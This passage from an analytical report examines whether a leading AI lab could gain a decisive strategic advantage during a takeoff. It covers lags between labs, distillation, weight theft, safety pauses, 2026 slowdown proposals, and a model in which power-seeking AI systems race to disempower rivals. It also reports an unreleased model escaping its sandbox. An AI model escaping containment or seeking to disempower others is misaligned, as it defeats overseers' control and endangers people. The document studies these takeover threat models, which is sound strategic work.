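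Even a takeoff that accelerates to strong superintelligence must slow down eventually, because technology has physical limits. Forethought expects a country that reached those limits first to stop growing while others caught up. It could keep its advantage permanently only if, before the others caught up, it had secured something they could not copy, such as most of the energy and material in the solar system.

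## Whether the lag holds while progress speeds up

Comparing T with L assumes that the lag stays the same length while research accelerates. With AI research ten times as fast, a one-year lag may shrink to five weeks if the runner-up speeds up at the same time as the leader. The lag may still be a year if the runner-up speeds up only after building a comparable system of its own.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

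In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) gave a chance of at least 30 percent that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted Paul Christiano's prediction of a future like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took that prediction to mean that no single project could dominate, because progress would come from many projects that traded with and copied one another, but Kokotajlo rejected that inference.

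He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be decisive.

The leader would also have to keep such a lead, and Kokotajlo expected it could. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he did not expect them to become 10 to 100 times faster too. He also did not expect investors to lose patience that much sooner, since DeepMind had lost something like a billion dollars a year for years. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", using public research while keeping their own results secret. The leader starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through. He equated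 those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but by his own multiplier they equal only 5 to 50 years. They reach his 30-year benchmark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

A few months later he noticed a more serious mistake, which he explained around January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has and the runner-up lacks, and the time the runner-up needs to find them. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. His first post gave reasons to think the leader's stock of secret ideas would grow, and he had wrongly assumed the lead in years would last as well.

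To illustrate the difference, Kokotajlo describes two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. As with the cyclists in Bostrom's comparison, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. He then adds a wind that blows on both cars equally and supplies 90 percent of the front car's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the front car's lead in seconds becomes much shorter.

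When an AI project speeds up through research it does for itself and keeps, its speed depends on how far it has progressed, as a car's speed on a ramp depends on where it is. A rival that follows the same path later stays the same amount of time behind. Advances that rivals can use too speed up both projects at once, like wind pushing two cars, and this shortens the lag. Two cars 30 meters apart and moving at 10 meters per second are three seconds apart. If a gust brings both to 30 meters per second at the same moment, they are still 30 meters apart, but only one second apart.

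Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up. If the leader produces only a small fraction of that progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive and that such leads are fairly common, but he no longer thought a project had a good chance of keeping one for several years.

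A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that he had no data to settle it. The answer affects how large an advantage conquest requires, but whether two takeoffs overlap depends only on time.

### Twelve months ahead, ten times as fast

If a leader is twelve months ahead when it reaches the human baseline, its progress then becomes ten times as fast, and its takeoff lasts six months, it will make 60 months of progress at the old pace during the takeoff.

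If the extra speed comes entirely from the leader's own AI, the runner-up continues at the old pace and needs the full twelve months to reach the baseline, so the leader finishes its takeoff six months before the runner-up starts. If it comes from advances open to everyone, the runner-up also immediately becomes ten times as fast and finishes the remaining twelve months of work in 1.2 months. The two takeoffs then overlap for 4.8 months, and the runner-up finishes its takeoff 1.2 months after the leader.

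The capability gap differs just as much between the two cases. When the leader finishes in the private case, it is ahead by 66 months of progress at the old pace, because the runner-up has covered only six of the twelve months it was behind. In the shared case, the leader is still ahead by twelve months of progress when it finishes.

A mixed case lies between these extremes. Let q be the share of the extra speed that is open to everyone. The leader moves at ten times the old pace, and the runner-up, until it has a comparable system of its own, moves at 1 + 9q times the old pace. The lag at the baseline is then

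L = 12 / (1 + 9q) months

| Share of the extra speed open to all (q) | Runner-up's speed before its takeoff | Lag in months | Result for a six-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | Leader finishes 6 months before the runner-up starts |
| 10% | 1.9 | 6.3 | Leader finishes about 10 days before |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.2 | Overlap of 2.8 months |
| 50% | 5.5 | 2.2 | Overlap of 3.8 months |
| 90% | 9.1 | 1.3 | Overlap of 4.7 months |
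| 100% | 10 | 1.2 | Overlap of 4.8 months |

The lag falls quickly even if the leader keeps most of the extra speed to itself. To avoid any overlap, the leader must keep at least eight ninths of it. If a three-month lead is enough, as in Bostrom's example of a leader that wins despite overlap, the leader must keep two thirds.

Bostrom's argument relies on speed to make the takeoff (T) shorter than the lag (L), so a faster takeoff helps the leader only if its rivals don't speed up as much. If everyone speeds up a hundredfold, the leader's takeoff shrinks from 60 months to 18 days, but the lag shrinks from twelve months to less than four days. The takeoff is still five times as long as the lag. With fully shared acceleration, the leader finishes before a rival starts only if its lead at the old pace was longer than the whole takeoff would have been at that pace. In this example the lead would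 have to exceed 60 months, and none of the six lags in Bostrom's table did.

The tenfold speed-up is a rather high assumption. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A fully shared threefold speed-up would cut a twelve-month lag to four months. But the leading American labs are now only about two months apart, so a shared tenfold speed-up would leave the runner-up about six days behind.

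### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

Whether only the leading project gains the extra speed depends on where the takeoff happens. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defended a *local* takeoff, meaning one inside a single project that uses a small part of the world's resources. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him predicting a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson accepted that AI might make the whole economy grow much faster, but thought it implausible that one small project would pull away from the rest.

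Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By Hanson's account, Engelbart understood the power of computers and what the tools would look like long before others did. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

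Hanson doubted that a visit to the future to see modern software would have made much difference, because effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He thought the same was true of AI. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice among reasonable architectures, or overall system designs, make a huge difference. If progress consists of many small improvements that people sell or share, most of any speed-up will reach everyone. Hanson also pointed out that farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life did, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

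Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage, the tendency of early wins to make later ones easier, explained why the human species succeeded and Engelbart failed. A mouse helped Engelbart's staff work but did not make them smarter, so each round of improvement added little to the next. An AI that rewrites itself improves its own ability to make further improvements. Hanson replied that he saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

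AI's development since then supports Hanson's description of progress better than his conclusion. Anthropic writes that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of accumulation Hanson described. But Anthropic adds that its models now do this kind of work well. In one of its standard tests, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

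If a lab can run the equivalent of millions of researchers on its own machines, as Chan and colleagues estimate for an expert-level system, one company could produce the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought required a community of thousands of independent people. His argument is strongest for the years before that, when labs still depend on outsiders for many of their ideas and tools.

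Whether the lag holds also depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the feedback loop in AI software, which a single lab could drive by fully automating its research, from loops that run through other parts of AI development. If faster progress comes from better chips, chipmakers will want to sell them to several labs, so the runner-up benefits too.

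### One project against the rest of the world

Critics of a local takeoff often object that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Everyone else is trying to innovate too, and if AI speeds up research everywhere, the whole world should accelerate faster than any one part of it. Kokotajlo recounts replying to this objection that a superintelligence could outpace the world. The other person answered that this would be true in a world of humans, but that by then the rest of the world would be going through its own intelligence explosion.

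Kokotajlo's better answer is that the leader can stay ahead without finding ideas faster than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, each project finds ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use all the public ideas and its own secret ones. The leader publishes none of its own ideas. Since every project can use the public ideas, the one with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more.

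Kokotajlo gives no figures for his answer, but a simple example shows how little it proves. Say the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leader finds and hoards 10, and the runner-up hoards 8. The leader gains 100 ideas a year and the runner-up 98, so the leader pulls two ideas further ahead each year, even though it produces far fewer ideas than the rest of the world. But the runner-up gains two ideas in about a week, so a year of this adds only about a week to the leader's lead. Kokotajlo's answer establishes that the lead in ideas grows, but he later realized he had confused this with a lead in time.

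The objection is therefore wrong as stated, but a weaker version of it holds. A leader can keep its lead in time without producing more than everyone else combined, but it must produce most of its own acceleration. With the twelve-month lead and six-month takeoff above, it has to supply eight ninths of the extra speed. A lab whose own AI does nearly all its research might supply that much, but an ordinary company in a fast-growing industry supplies far less.

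In his review, Kokotajlo considered a middle position, in which about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research takes place inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but he gave no calculation. In the example above, the lag falls to 1.6 months if 30 percent of the extra speed is private, so he must have been relying on the lead in ideas or on the leader's share rising later.

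A company that hoards its technology and sells nothing may also run out of money while its competitors reinvest their profits. This problem was more serious in 2019 than it is now, because the leading labs now earn billions of dollars by selling access to their models while keeping the methods behind them secret. It is harder for the labs to keep the models' help to themselves, since anyone who buys access can use it.

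Other projects might also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Unpublished methods

Outsiders have to estimate how much progress is private. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used the computing power that went into each model, its release date and its developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They counted improvements that appeared across all developers in a given period as shared progress, and a developer's lasting advantage as its "secret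 sauce".

Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30 to 85 percent. This is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, a scale that suits scores that cannot exceed 100 percent. More computing power added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies' methods added 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its computing power inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

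These figures roughly calibrate the mixed case. The three gains add up to 3.9, of which private methods make up 8 percent, shared progress 18 percent and computing power 74 percent. Computing power could be counted as private, because a lab has its own chips, or as shared, because its rivals buy more chips at about the same time. Counting it as private makes q 18 percent and cuts a twelve-month lag to 4.6 months, while counting it as shared makes q 92 percent and cuts the lag to 1.3 months. Either way, the runner-up's takeoff would start before a six-month takeoff by the leader ended.

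But the calibration could easily be wrong for a takeoff. The data end before AI did much of the research, and they exclude reasoning models. The figures for the computing power used for the largest closed models are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues also treat each company's advantage as constant. If one lab keeps a method secret for six months before others find it, the method will therefore mostly show up as shared progress, even though six months would be long enough for an entire short takeoff.

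The best labs have become more secretive about how they build their models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they make public, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to its 2023 level. The index covers much more than research methods, so it is only indirect evidence of secrecy about them. Secrecy cannot stop a rival from finding the same method independently and does not by itself prevent theft.

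### Internal research tools

A lab can also speed up its rivals by selling them a good AI research assistant, even if it publishes nothing. Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If OpenAI then sold access to GPT-8, a rival could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the models in between. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

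Anthropic tried to prevent something like it in June 2026. The documentation for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), describes limits on the model's help with frontier language models, including the software for their initial training and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it set the limits because recent models can speed up their own development. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to hold back competitors. At first, some requests went to a less capable model without the user being told. After protests, Anthropic agreed within days to make the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026).

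Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group fast.ai, argued that if the lab with the top model wanted to slow down self-improvement, it should stop using the model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic's limits did the opposite, although they left the model's help with ordinary programming largely open to everyone.

Much of the measured speed-up so far comes from tools that rivals can buy. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled output at Anthropic, which sells them. But using them as heavily as the labs do is expensive. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Another large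 lab can afford this, but a university group of 50 people would need about $7.5 million a year to match the median.

The labs also use their newest models before anyone else can. Participants at a July 2025 workshop, some of them from the labs, confirmed this, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that a huge acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started to operate outside it. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Half expected the labs to keep them internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. Some pointed to commercial pressure and leaks as reasons the models might not stay internal. A lab could also sell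 a weaker version while keeping the full one.

A delay in release is a mixed case of its own, because the acceleration is private at first and shared later. In the earlier example, let the leader release its system d months after reaching the baseline, and let the release make the runner-up ten times as fast from then on. By that date the runner-up has done d months of work at the old pace, and it does the remaining 12 − d ten times as fast:

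L = d + (12 − d) / 10 = 1.2 + 0.9d months

The release delays for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Mythos-class models were two to four months. In this example, delays of that length give a lag of 3.0 to 4.8 months, so a six-month takeoff would still overlap with the runner-up's. A delay of more than 5.3 months would prevent the overlap. The leader could therefore preserve much of the lag by delaying release a few months longer than labs recently have, or by releasing only a version that is poor at AI research. A lab in the middle of a takeoff would have strong reasons to do one or the other.

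### Concentration of computing power

If AI systems do the research, a lab's share of the world's research effort depends largely on its share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

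On these figures, OpenAI used about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the five labs together used about 36 percent. In 2025 OpenAI devoted only about half of its share to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. A lab of this size is larger than the tiny project Hanson had in mind, but it has far less computing power than the rest of the world combined. If the five labs do nearly all the relevant research, OpenAI's share is closer to Kokotajlo's 30 percent, since it had about 28 percent of their combined computing power.

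Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta rent chips to OpenAI or Anthropic, so a leader that wanted many more chips quickly would depend on suppliers that also serve its rivals.

All this separates the leading labs from everyone else much more than it separates them from each other. OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind in computing power was about 10 percent, well within the margin of error. Anthropic had about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI, but Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on it is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. The runner-up will probably be another of these labs, with its own secret methods, internal models and very large supply of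 chips.

If two labs keep their work to themselves and accelerate along the same curve, the lag between them stays the same, so a lab that starts its takeoff two months ahead also finishes two months ahead. Secrecy alone doesn't lengthen the lag. It grows only if the leader gains faster than its rival does at the same stage of development, for instance because the leader's success brings in more money and chips. RAND has modelled competition between rival blocs and found that, depending on the assumptions, either the competitors converge or an early advantage in technology or deployment compounds until the gap cannot be closed.

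## How copying, theft and a slowdown by the leader shorten the lag

A runner-up can shorten its lag by copying the leader's ideas, training on the output of the leader's models or stealing a model. The lag can also shrink if the leader pauses to make its system safer. A lag of six months at the start of a takeoff could therefore be two weeks by the end.

### Imitation

Bostrom says that imitation slows the leader and helps those behind it, but he doubts that this effect keeps getting stronger as the lead grows. A follower that is too far behind may be unable to use what it learns about the leader's work. The leader may have moved to a more advanced kind of system, so that its later improvements don't work on the follower's older one. The leader may also become better at keeping secrets, since an AI system has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

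If Bostrom is right, copying shortens the lag mainly before the takeoff and early in it, while the two systems are still similar. The capability gap can widen very quickly after the crossover point, so a rival would find the leader's newest work hardest to use at the stage when it would help most.

Copying an idea takes time even after it is published. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that putting an idea into practice takes work, so whoever has it first enjoys a short monopoly. He adds that firms do original research partly to keep the skills they need to absorb other people's results. A lab that only copied might gradually lose those skills.

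Leading labs already try to keep useful information from rivals. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

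### Distillation

Bostrom's point about followers who fall too far behind assumes they need to understand the leader's methods. *Distillation* largely removes that need. The follower collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower's model can learn to do much of what the stronger model does without the follower finding out how the leader built it.

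*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether distillation, copied ideas and talented staff could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Some Chinese labs face roughly that disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A shortcut narrows such a gap only if it helps the lab with less computing power more than it helps the leader.

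Hiring does little to shorten the lag. Researchers who move from a rich lab to a poor one take ideas with them, but others move the opposite way. Rich labs also pay more. Salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copied ideas help somewhat more, especially once the leader has shown that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method might still need about three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so even with copying, they evidently still have to find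 out for themselves what works.

The best case for distillation comes from Epoch AI, which found that smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 did as well on a test of graduate-level science as models that had used several times as much computing power in their initial training. On a mathematics test, they matched models that had used far more than that. The large difference between the two results suggests that the gains are partly specific to the test. Epoch tentatively guesses that, across a broader range of abilities, distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it.

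Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. But a small model can learn only part of what the data contains. R1 answered 71.5 percent of the science questions correctly, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8 percent. A follower with too little computing power to use everything in the leader's answers is a modern counterpart to Bostrom's cyclist.

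Distillation also requires access to the leader's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently waited two to four months before releasing a model. If a rival then needs three months to train on the model's output, it is five to seven months behind. It might save some of that time by adapting a model it already has. Even so, a three-month takeoff in secret would probably be over before distillation could help a rival. In a two-year takeoff with regular releases, a rival could repeat this process several times. Copying therefore weakens Bostrom's argument much more if the takeoff is moderate than if it is fast.

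### Stealing a model

A rival that steals the model can avoid both the release delay and the training run. It mainly needs the model's *weights*, the parameter values that training produces, which fit in an ordinary computer file. A two-terabyte file, for example, takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, although a thief who wanted to avoid notice would probably send it more slowly.

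The weights of today's models are of limited use for building a better one, because they don't come with the training data or the skills of the people who made them. The weights of a system that can do AI research are much more valuable, since the system can work out how to improve itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a government with a stolen copy of such a system could start its own intelligence explosion. If that government was also less cautious than the leader, it might finish first.

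In the reading group that KatjaGrace led, the participant who argued that a spy with the leader's code could simply run it also noted that the leader could disguise the code or guard its machines more closely. But he thought that anyone able to spy that well was probably a government and could afford a team to work out how the stolen system operated.

Another participant pointed out that Bostrom had written only of closely monitoring the leader, which need not include having its code. That answers the objection to Bostrom's claim that switching to the leader's approach could take many months, but it doesn't address actual theft. Theft also partly weakens the later replies about noticing that one's own approach will lose and about having different computers. Someone who plans to steal a model has presumably already recognized its value, and switching to the leader's approach is easier if the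 stolen system can explain it. Theft would not, however, relieve a shortage of suitable computers, the one obstacle it leaves fully in place.

### How likely a theft is

There is little public evidence on how well the labs could resist a determined government. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security was so poor that China could infiltrate American labs with almost no effort, but his essay called for better security and is now more than two years old. More recent evidence is indirect. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This shows that a leading lab's internal barriers can fail, although the escape was not a theft of weights. A lab whose model was stolen might also never find out, or might have reasons not to announce it.

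In 2019 Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research. He cited the Soviet bomb's four-year lag as evidence that a lead can survive spying. He acknowledged that Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought whole economies leaked far more than AI projects would. He was not particularly confident, because AI might make spying either easier or harder.

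If he is right, theft is much less likely during a fast takeoff than during a slow one. Suppose spies steal a leading lab's best model once every two years on average, with the same chance in every month. The probability of at least one theft is then about 12 percent during a three-month takeoff and 78 percent during a three-year one. If spying sped up tenfold along with research, the probability for the three-month takeoff would rise to 71 percent.

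His argument has two weaknesses. First, the Soviet spies stole documents, whereas a stolen model is a finished product, so one successful theft could wipe out most of a lead even if such successes are rare. Second, AI systems have become good at hacking since he wrote, and the open models that anyone can download are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at it. A spy agency could therefore use AI to help steal a model, though the leader would have better AI for its defense.

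### A theft one month into the takeoff

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts three months. Without a theft, the leader finishes its takeoff three months before the runner-up starts its own. Now suppose the runner-up steals the leader's system one month into the takeoff and needs two weeks to get it running. For simplicity, both projects follow the same path at speeds proportional to their computing power.

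| | No theft, equal computing power | Theft, equal computing power | Theft, one tenth of the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up enters takeoff | Month 6 | Month 1.5 | Month 1.5 |
| Runner-up's level when the leader finishes (month 3) | Three months short of the baseline | The leader's level at month 2.5 | The leader's level at month 1.15 |
| Runner-up finishes | Month 9 | Month 3.5 | Month 21.5 |

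With equal computing power, the six-month lag shrinks to the two weeks it took to get the stolen system running. The original lead no longer matters, so the thief would still finish at month 3.5 if the leader had been two years ahead.

With one tenth of the computing power, the thief needs 20 months for the part of the takeoff that takes the leader two months. The thief still gains a great deal, because without the theft it would have started at month 6 and taken 30 months, finishing at month 36. But by the time the leader finishes, the thief has advanced only about as far as the leader did in the five days after the theft.

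When the thief finishes depends on how strongly progress responds to computing power. If having a tenth of the computing power made research only about three times slower, the thief would finish shortly before month 8. Under the formula used by Chan and colleagues, with their average value for the effect of extra research labor, research would be about 25 times slower and the thief would need more than four years. The leader finishes well ahead in either case. Methods that get more out of the same chips won't help the thief catch up if the leader can use them too.

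The takeoffs overlap in both theft cases, because the runner-up enters its takeoff at month 1.5 and the leader finishes at month 3. Comparing L with T therefore fails to distinguish a rival two weeks behind from one a year and a half behind. In general, if the theft comes x months into the takeoff and the thief needs s months to get the system running, there is overlap if

x + s < T

A thief can even finish sooner by failing to meet this condition. If the thief with one tenth of the computing power waits until month 2.5, it gets the system running at month 3, just as the leader finishes, so the takeoffs don't overlap. But it has stolen a much better system and finishes at month 8 instead of month 21.5. A thief with few chips gains by waiting, as long as the leader hasn't become too hard to rob by then.

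A two-week lag could still matter a great deal. Suppose the takeoff begins at the crossover point and follows Bostrom's 18-month curve, compressed into three months. When the leader has improved a thousandfold, a thief two weeks behind with equal computing power has improved only about eightfold. The leader would be more than 120 times as capable, but would have only two weeks to use that advantage.

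### Spending the lead

A leader that worries about losing control of its system may want to stop and check it. Situational Awareness suggests that a leader might give up part of its lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its computing power to safety research. Aschenbrenner thinks this would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

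If the leader pauses for P months during its takeoff, it finishes before the runner-up starts only if

T + P < L

A pause before the takeoff has the same effect, but it shortens L instead of lengthening T. With a three-month takeoff and a six-month lead, the leader could pause for just under three months and still finish before the runner-up started. If it paused for six months, the runner-up would catch up, and both projects would finish at month 9. If the leader instead moved half of its computing power to safety work and slowed down in proportion, its takeoff would last six months, and the runner-up would start as the leader finished.

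When the leader slows down to be careful, its lead shrinks. The leading American labs have recently been about two months apart on released models. None of them could pause for long without being overtaken, unless it had a much larger secret lead or its rivals paused as well.

A theft makes a pause more dangerous. In the example above, a leader that didn't know about the theft would think it had three months to spare. If it paused for two of them to work on safety, it would finish at month 5, six weeks after a thief with equal computing power. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power wouldn't finish until month 21.5, so the leader could pause for more than a year and still be first. Because a thief can't copy a data center, a lead in computing power gives some protection that a lead in time does not.

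OpenAI has already given up some time for safety. Heath reported in August 2026 that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the escape from the sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The two accounts may describe the same pause. Outsiders can't tell how many months of lead OpenAI lost without knowing how long it paused and what its rivals achieved in the meantime.

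### The 2026 proposals to slow down

A leader could be more cautious if its rivals slowed down too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which presents a plan for this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the last stage of development would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Several companies in different countries would advance slowly together and be open about everything except their models' weights.

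A slowdown shared by every project wouldn't by itself change the ratio of L to T, because it would lengthen both in proportion. But sharing methods would help the runner-up catch up, which would shorten L while T stayed long. The plan would therefore make overlap very likely, by design. Keeping the weights secret would still stop a less careful project from getting a finished system all at once.

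Bostrom warned that sharing code and research could bring competitors so close together that none could win while using a safety method that caused delay. The AI Futures Project's plan tries to avoid this by having governments verify that everyone has slowed down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains why it needs China's participation. In the scenario, American analysts insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would continue its research. A Chinese lab seven months behind would then catch up by the end of a seven-month American pause.

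At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a different proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a version by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each lab individually commits to wait until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a given milestone.

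Such limits would lengthen T by adding waits, and they would shorten L because the leader would have to stop first. If the leader waits W months at a limit and the runner-up needs L months to get there, the lag falls to L − W, or to zero if W is at least L. With labs two months apart, one two-month wait would bring them level. From then on, the first lab to prove its safeguards would lead the takeoff, even if it had been behind in capability.

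A limit on progress shortens the lag only if it slows the leader. Pachocki proposed measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A lab could stay below the limit by this measure while its systems kept improving. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

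A project that broke an agreement to slow down would go through its takeoff at its own speed. Aschenbrenner considers arms control around superintelligence extremely unstable because a secret dash could bring a decisive advantage. If an unrestricted takeoff would last three months, the other labs would have less than three months to discover the dash and respond, even if the agreement had stretched the takeoff over ten years.

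## Whether finishing first means facing no rival

A leader that finishes its takeoff before anyone else starts has the world's only superintelligence, but it has not yet stopped its rivals. The runner-up is still working, and several governments have nuclear weapons. If both takeoffs last equally long, the runner-up finishes after a delay equal to the leader's head start, L. Whether that gives the leader enough time to stop its rivals depends on what it would have to do to them and how quickly they can protect themselves.

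### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled this contest in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. It seems to have stayed a draft, since the Center's profile page, *Simon Goldstein*, lists a journal for one of his other papers but not for this one.

The model has two AI systems that both seek power. An *attack* is any action by one system that permanently disempowers an opponent that has no defense, and a completed defense stops every attack. A system's takeoff ends when it is acting freely and can attack or defend, which may happen before it is a superintelligence. Let A be the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack after its takeoff ends, and D the time the runner-up needs to plan and set up a defense after its own takeoff ends.

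Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at T + A. The runner-up starts L later, so its defense is ready at L + T + D. The leader ends up as the only power if its attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D, or simply A < L + D

The length of the takeoff makes no difference because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defense equally. If both takeoffs took a year longer, the leader would attack a year later and find the runner-up just as unprepared.

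The leader wins whenever an attack takes less time than either the lag or a defense. In an example where the lag is probably months and the other two times are probably days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add up the probabilities of these cases and get at least a 92 percent chance of a single power. They also work out two cases in which all three times follow a bell curve. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are illustrations of the model, not estimates.

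| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defense time | Chance of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | nearly 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.003 |

In the second case, the attack takes 30 units on average and the runner-up is ready after 18. The chance of a single power is very sensitive to the lag. It would rise from 0.3 percent to about 75 percent if the average lag rose from 15 to 30 and the spreads stayed the same.

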